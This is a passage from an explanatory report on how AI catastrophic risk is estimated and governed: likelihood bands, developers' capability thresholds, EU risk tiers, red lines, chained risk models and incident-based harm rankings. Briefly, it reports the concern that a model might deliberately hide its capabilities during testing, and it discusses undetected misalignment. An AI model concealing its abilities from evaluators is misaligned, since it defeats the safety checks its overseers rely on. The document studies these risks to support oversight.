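Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands to avoid false precision. Toby Ord's estimates in his book *The Precipice* are similarly meant to show the right order of magnitude, not a precise probability, according to a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

A broad band can also survive serious doubts about its source. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the Delphi method is worthless for this purpose, and that the right estimate for dangerous capabilities would then be 1%. The combined estimate is

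0.5 × 21.5% + 0.5 × 1% = 11.25%,

which is still in the top row. The assessor has thrown away half the evidence without changing the band.

Some decisions need only a rough estimate of likelihood. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing American dam safety guidelines. A regulator deciding whether to require precautions from AI developers would reach the same answer whether the chance was 12% or 25%.

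Placing a risk in a tenfold band still means claiming to know its probability within a factor of ten. The two estimates for influenza research differed by a factor of more than ten million, so anyone who placed that risk in one row would have been claiming to know more than the scientists did. The top row, by contrast, is too coarse, because it covers both a 12% and a 95% chance of disaster, which most people would want to distinguish.

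A likelihood band also doesn't show how it was estimated. An asteroid impact and an AI catastrophe could share a cell, even though astronomers counted craters to rate the asteroid risk and a panel guessed at the AI risk. The two call for different responses, because more research would probably change the asteroid's rating very little, while a year of better evidence could move the AI risk by several rows. The band doesn't show disagreement either, so a row that everyone accepts looks the same as one an assessor reached by averaging 1% and 70%.

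Uncertainty about likelihood sometimes has little effect on the rating. In Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix, a disaster that kills 800 million people is HSL-6. The tournament estimates run from 0.01% to 0.35%, a 35-fold range, but almost all of that range has a rating of 8. The uncertainty matters more to someone deciding how much to spend, because expected deaths range from 80,000 to 2.8 million.

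The objections are decisive against a single band given on its own, but they are much weaker if the assessor marks every row that a reasonable estimate could fall in and notes what the estimates are based on. For that disaster, the entry might read "LL-5 to LL-6 by 2030, opinion only, forecasts from 2022". Few readers would mistake this for a measurement, and the date would show that the forecasts were made before most of the progress the forecasters underestimated.

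## What AI developers and regulators use in place of a likelihood rating

The companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly test what those models can do and base their safety measures on the results. They rarely publish a probability for any catastrophe.

### Capability thresholds

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a *capability threshold* in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as the point at which a specific ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. It lists twelve developers that have published policies of this kind.

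The developer names a dangerous ability, then tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, the developer must add safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models with this ability, Anthropic filters dangerous requests and answers, exempts only vetted users from the filters, and guards against theft of the model.

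OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for a model's abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI holds back a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of releasing it, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts by identifying dangerous levels of ability, and Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

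A developer can apply a capability threshold without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The developer only has to find out whether the model could contribute to one, which testers can investigate before release and without a record of past disasters. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but note that it avoids the compounding uncertainties of likelihood estimates and still takes account of how bad the harm could be.

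The national blackout shows what this approach leaves out. Its 2% likelihood combined the chances of an attack (50%), a break-in (20%) and a failure to contain it (20%). A test of hacking ability is mainly evidence about the break-in. If a new model doubled that chance to 40%, the likelihood of a blackout would be

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4%.

But if there were only a 5% chance that anyone would attack, it would be

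0.05 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4%.

The model would get the same test score in both cases, and the developer would add the same safeguards, although one risk is ten times the other.

Tests can also miss an ability, because a model that fails a dangerous task might have succeeded with better instructions. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year of testing and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, though the company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. Raman and colleagues add that a model might deliberately hide what it can do.

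Some thresholds are hard to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If the resources and methods behind AI normally improved ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. To apply the second test, Anthropic has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

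In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A threshold that depends on this much judgement loses much of its advantage over a likelihood estimate.

### How likelihood comes back

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, explains that the original 2023 version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't, because if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections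 would set the pace of development. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place promises that the company would break.

The new recommendations rely more on arguments than on fixed safeguards. At the weapons threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. Judging that argument still requires some idea of how likely such harm was before.

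Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks from its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) states that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed, and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". (A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend.) A reader might take these phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of preventing the harm, which would leave a risk of at most 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4%. A reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 5% would get at most 2%, which falls in a different row of a matrix with tenfold bands.

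Developers can also act without a threshold. Anthropic says it remains free to pause development even when its policy does not require it to. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause may protect people better than a threshold would, but outsiders cannot count on one if it is left to the company's discretion.

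### What the companies' promises leave out

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies could have scored much higher by copying their competitors, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

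Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to get help with a biological weapon from a model, and that its filters stop 99% of them, so ten get through. Whether the filters are good enough depends on the chance that one of the ten causes a catastrophe, and on how large a chance the company is willing to take. If the company has stated neither, nobody outside it can check its judgment that the filters are good enough.

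Stelling and colleagues propose that each developer state its maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity. The developer would then pair each warning level with a required level of protection and explain why that protection keeps the risk below the maximum. Developers would still use capability thresholds, but would base them on an estimate of likelihood.

Several companies also measured the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, which could let standards slip across the industry. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, but a promise to "consider" something is difficult to violate.

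Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Some of the policies, including Google DeepMind's, have since changed. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the April 2026 version an improvement but found that it still relied on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

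### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union has made thresholds something regulators can inspect. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose large-scale, or "systemic", risks. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing and following the EU's Code of Practice. The Code names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*).

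For each risk, the developer works out how its model could lead to harm and defines *systemic risk tiers*, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the developer has a plan for the next one. The developer can add risk estimates to the tiers, or use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. It must also explain how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

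Here is an invented set of tiers for cyberattacks:

| Tier | What the model can do | When the developer accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain well-known attacks | It monitors for misuse |
| 2 | Carry out known attacks with a person's guidance | It also blocks harmful requests and checks who its customers are |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws without guidance | Only vetted security teams can use the model |

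A model at tier 2 would be acceptable with the measures in the middle row. Because of the safety margin, the developer would treat a model close to tier 3 as if it had reached tier 3.

This is like a matrix with only one axis. The developer rates the model's ability and looks up what to do, and likelihood affects the result only if the developer chose to include it. The AI Act does consider one factor that affects likelihood, how widely a model will spread. According to Raman and colleagues, the criteria for deciding which models pose systemic risks include the number of registered users and whether at least 10,000 businesses will have access. But a model's reach can bring it under the rules without changing its tier.

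The main weakness is that developers write their own tiers. Two companies with equally dangerous models could put the boundary in different places, so one could release its model while the other held back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the EU's systemic risks and the catastrophic risks in California's law, but OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. A regulator who reads the newer framework therefore still relies largely on thresholds that OpenAI chose.

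### Limits that a developer should never cross

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed ways to set these limits. Their proposals cover harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, as well as sudden catastrophes.

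For weapons of mass destruction, the proposed limit is the point where a model becomes substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. For cyberattacks, one sign that a model has crossed the limit is that attackers using it change their methods faster than defenders can adapt.

How much a new AI model appears to add to a risk depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory exercise using only the internet, and that each new model raises the figure by 4 percentage points. A company that compared each model with the previous one would see a rise of only 4 points each time, but after five models the success rate would be 30%, three times what it was at the start. Raman and colleagues warn against using existing models as the only baseline, especially for models that anyone can download,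 because a developer cannot take those back.

They also recommend a margin of safety. For models that will be downloadable, a developer might set the limit halfway to the ability of a human expert, because users can remove the safeguards and train the model further.

Uncertain test results need a margin as well. For example, a developer might set the limit at a 10-point rise in novices' success, then run a trial that finds a rise of 6 points with a confidence interval from 0 to 12. The model would pass if the developer compared the average with the limit, but fail if the developer used the top of the interval. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger trial when the interval overlaps the limit. With four times as many participants, the interval would be about half as wide. If the average stayed at 6, the interval would run from 3 to 9 and the model would pass either way.

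A low limit will sometimes stop a harmless model. Raman and colleagues accept that letting a novice learn about a weapon may be tolerable if the novice has almost no chance of getting the materials. They would still set the limit low, because nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. This is a reasonable way to handle ignorance when the possible harm is enormous, but the limit then reflects the lack of an estimate as well as the danger.

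Many of the limits also lack numbers. One example is a rise of "x%" in the reach of misinformation, where x is for others to fill in. Raman and colleagues omitted the numbers deliberately because they think governments should not leave such choices to companies. In a survey they cite, between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

### Multiplying along a chain of steps

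A *risk model* estimates the likelihood of harm, which a capability threshold leaves out. Touzet and colleagues divide it into a scenario that sets out each step from the hazard to the harm, and an estimate of the likelihood and severity of the events along the way. The US Food and Drug Administration already does something similar when it judges a faulty medical device. It considers how likely the device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt a patient, and how many patients are exposed.

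The blackout can serve as an example again, this time with a range for each step. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Step, within two years | Low | Middle | High | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group uses an AI model to attack the grid | 30% | 50% | 80% | 30% to 80% |
| The group gets into the control systems | 10% | 20% | 40% | 3% to 32% |
| The operators fail to contain the attack | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.3% to 12.8% |

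The middle estimate is still 2%, but the high estimate is less than 3 times the low one after the first step, about 11 times after the second and 43 times after the third. The final range covers all three likelihood rows of the small power-grid matrix near the start, so the rating could be medium or high.

Multiplying all the low numbers together, and all the high ones, exaggerates the uncertainty, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction unless their errors share a cause. Monte Carlo simulation allows for this. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the blackout is about 0.7% to 6%. This is much narrower than the range from multiplying the extremes, but its ends still differ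 by a factor of about nine, more than for any single step.

The steps themselves may also be connected. Suppose that half of the groups that might attack are skilled, with a 35% chance of getting in and a 35% chance of then beating the operators. For the other half, both chances are 5%. The averages are 20% and 20%, as in the table, and multiplying them gives 4%. But the right figure is

0.5 × 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 6.25%,

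because the groups that get in are mostly the skilled ones. With a 50% chance of an attack, the likelihood of a blackout is then about 3.1%, not 2%. Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such connections.

Capability tests provide evidence about particular steps in a risk model. Experts could estimate, for instance, that a group has a 20% chance of getting into the control systems with a model that solves a third of the tasks in a hacking test, and a 40% chance with one that solves nearly all of them. A new test score would then change the estimated likelihood of a blackout. Malcolm Murray and colleagues tried part of this in a 2025 pilot study, in which experts estimated probabilities using results from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The researchers found the method promising but in need of improvement.

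The weakest step is the experts' translation of test scores into probabilities, because a test has no real operators fighting back. Touzet and colleagues say researchers still have to check such translations against the real world. A risk model also covers only the scenarios that someone thought of. If attackers could black out the country by another route, the true likelihood would be higher than the model's estimate, however carefully each step was estimated.

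Even so, a chain of estimates is more useful than a single figure of 2%. Two people who disagree about the overall likelihood can find which step they disagree on. A grid operator can also see that halving the chance of failing to contain an attack would halve the likelihood of a blackout, whatever the probabilities of the other steps.

Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to build risk models, have independent experts audit them, and compare the results with a limit society has set in advance. They think probabilities alone are not enough for the worst outcomes. All five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with guarantees that certain events will not happen. AI developers cannot yet give many such guarantees, because they cannot fully explain how their models work.

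### Ranking harms without numbers

Some harms are hard to put on any numerical scale. Most people would struggle to say how many lost jobs are as bad as one ruined reputation. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) rank types of harm using only an order of severity and a database of past incidents.

Vei and colleagues used 816 expert annotations from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents. Each annotation records a type of harm and a group that suffered it. They then ranked nine groups by how serious it is for AI to harm them, from artists at 1 to the general public at 9. They say this ranking is only an illustration and that users can choose their own.

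For each type of harm, the method finds what share of the annotations fell on each group. It plots these shares in order of rank, and the area under the resulting curve is the score. A group with rank k adds a strip whose width is its share and whose average height is (k − 0.5) ÷ 9. Adding the strips gives a simple formula:

score = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of groups.

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, which means their average rank was just over 8. Physical harms scored 0.73 and financial and business harms 0.51.

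The method still relies partly on numerical severity. Users supply only an order, but averaging the ranks treats the gaps between them as equal. A harm that fell entirely on workers, with rank 5, would get the same score as one split evenly between artists and the general public, whose ranks of 1 and 9 also average 5. Whether the two harms are equally bad depends on how far apart the ranks are, which users never specify.

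The ranks are also based on who is harmed, not how badly, so a small nuisance to the general public outranks the death of a single user. This helps explain why political harms ranked higher than physical ones, which mostly affected users and vulnerable groups.

More surprisingly, the number of incidents hardly matters. Here are two invented types of harm with three groups, ranked from 1 to 3:

| | Artists (1) | Users (2) | General public (3) | Total | Score |
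|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Harm B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 0.4 |

Harm A gets a higher score than harm B because a larger share of its incidents affected the general public, even though harm B affected every group, including the public, more often. The method uses incident counts only to calculate these shares, so a score doesn't reflect how often a harm happens.

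Vei and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the ranking of groups. When they swapped neighbouring ranks up to five times, the order of the harms barely changed. A bigger disagreement about the ranking would matter much more. Reversing the whole ranking would change every score to 1 minus its old value and move political and economic harms from first place to last. The order of the harms also held up fairly well when they deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random. But random deletion tests only whether the database is large enough, and cannot reveal harms that people systematically fail to report.

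The method has no data on events that have never happened. Annotators can mark a harm as "potential", but it must still belong to an incident in the database. With no incidents of human extinction, each group's share would be zero divided by zero. If someone added an imaginary extinction and recorded it as harm to the general public, it would get the highest possible score, 0.94, whether its probability was one in ten or one in a billion.
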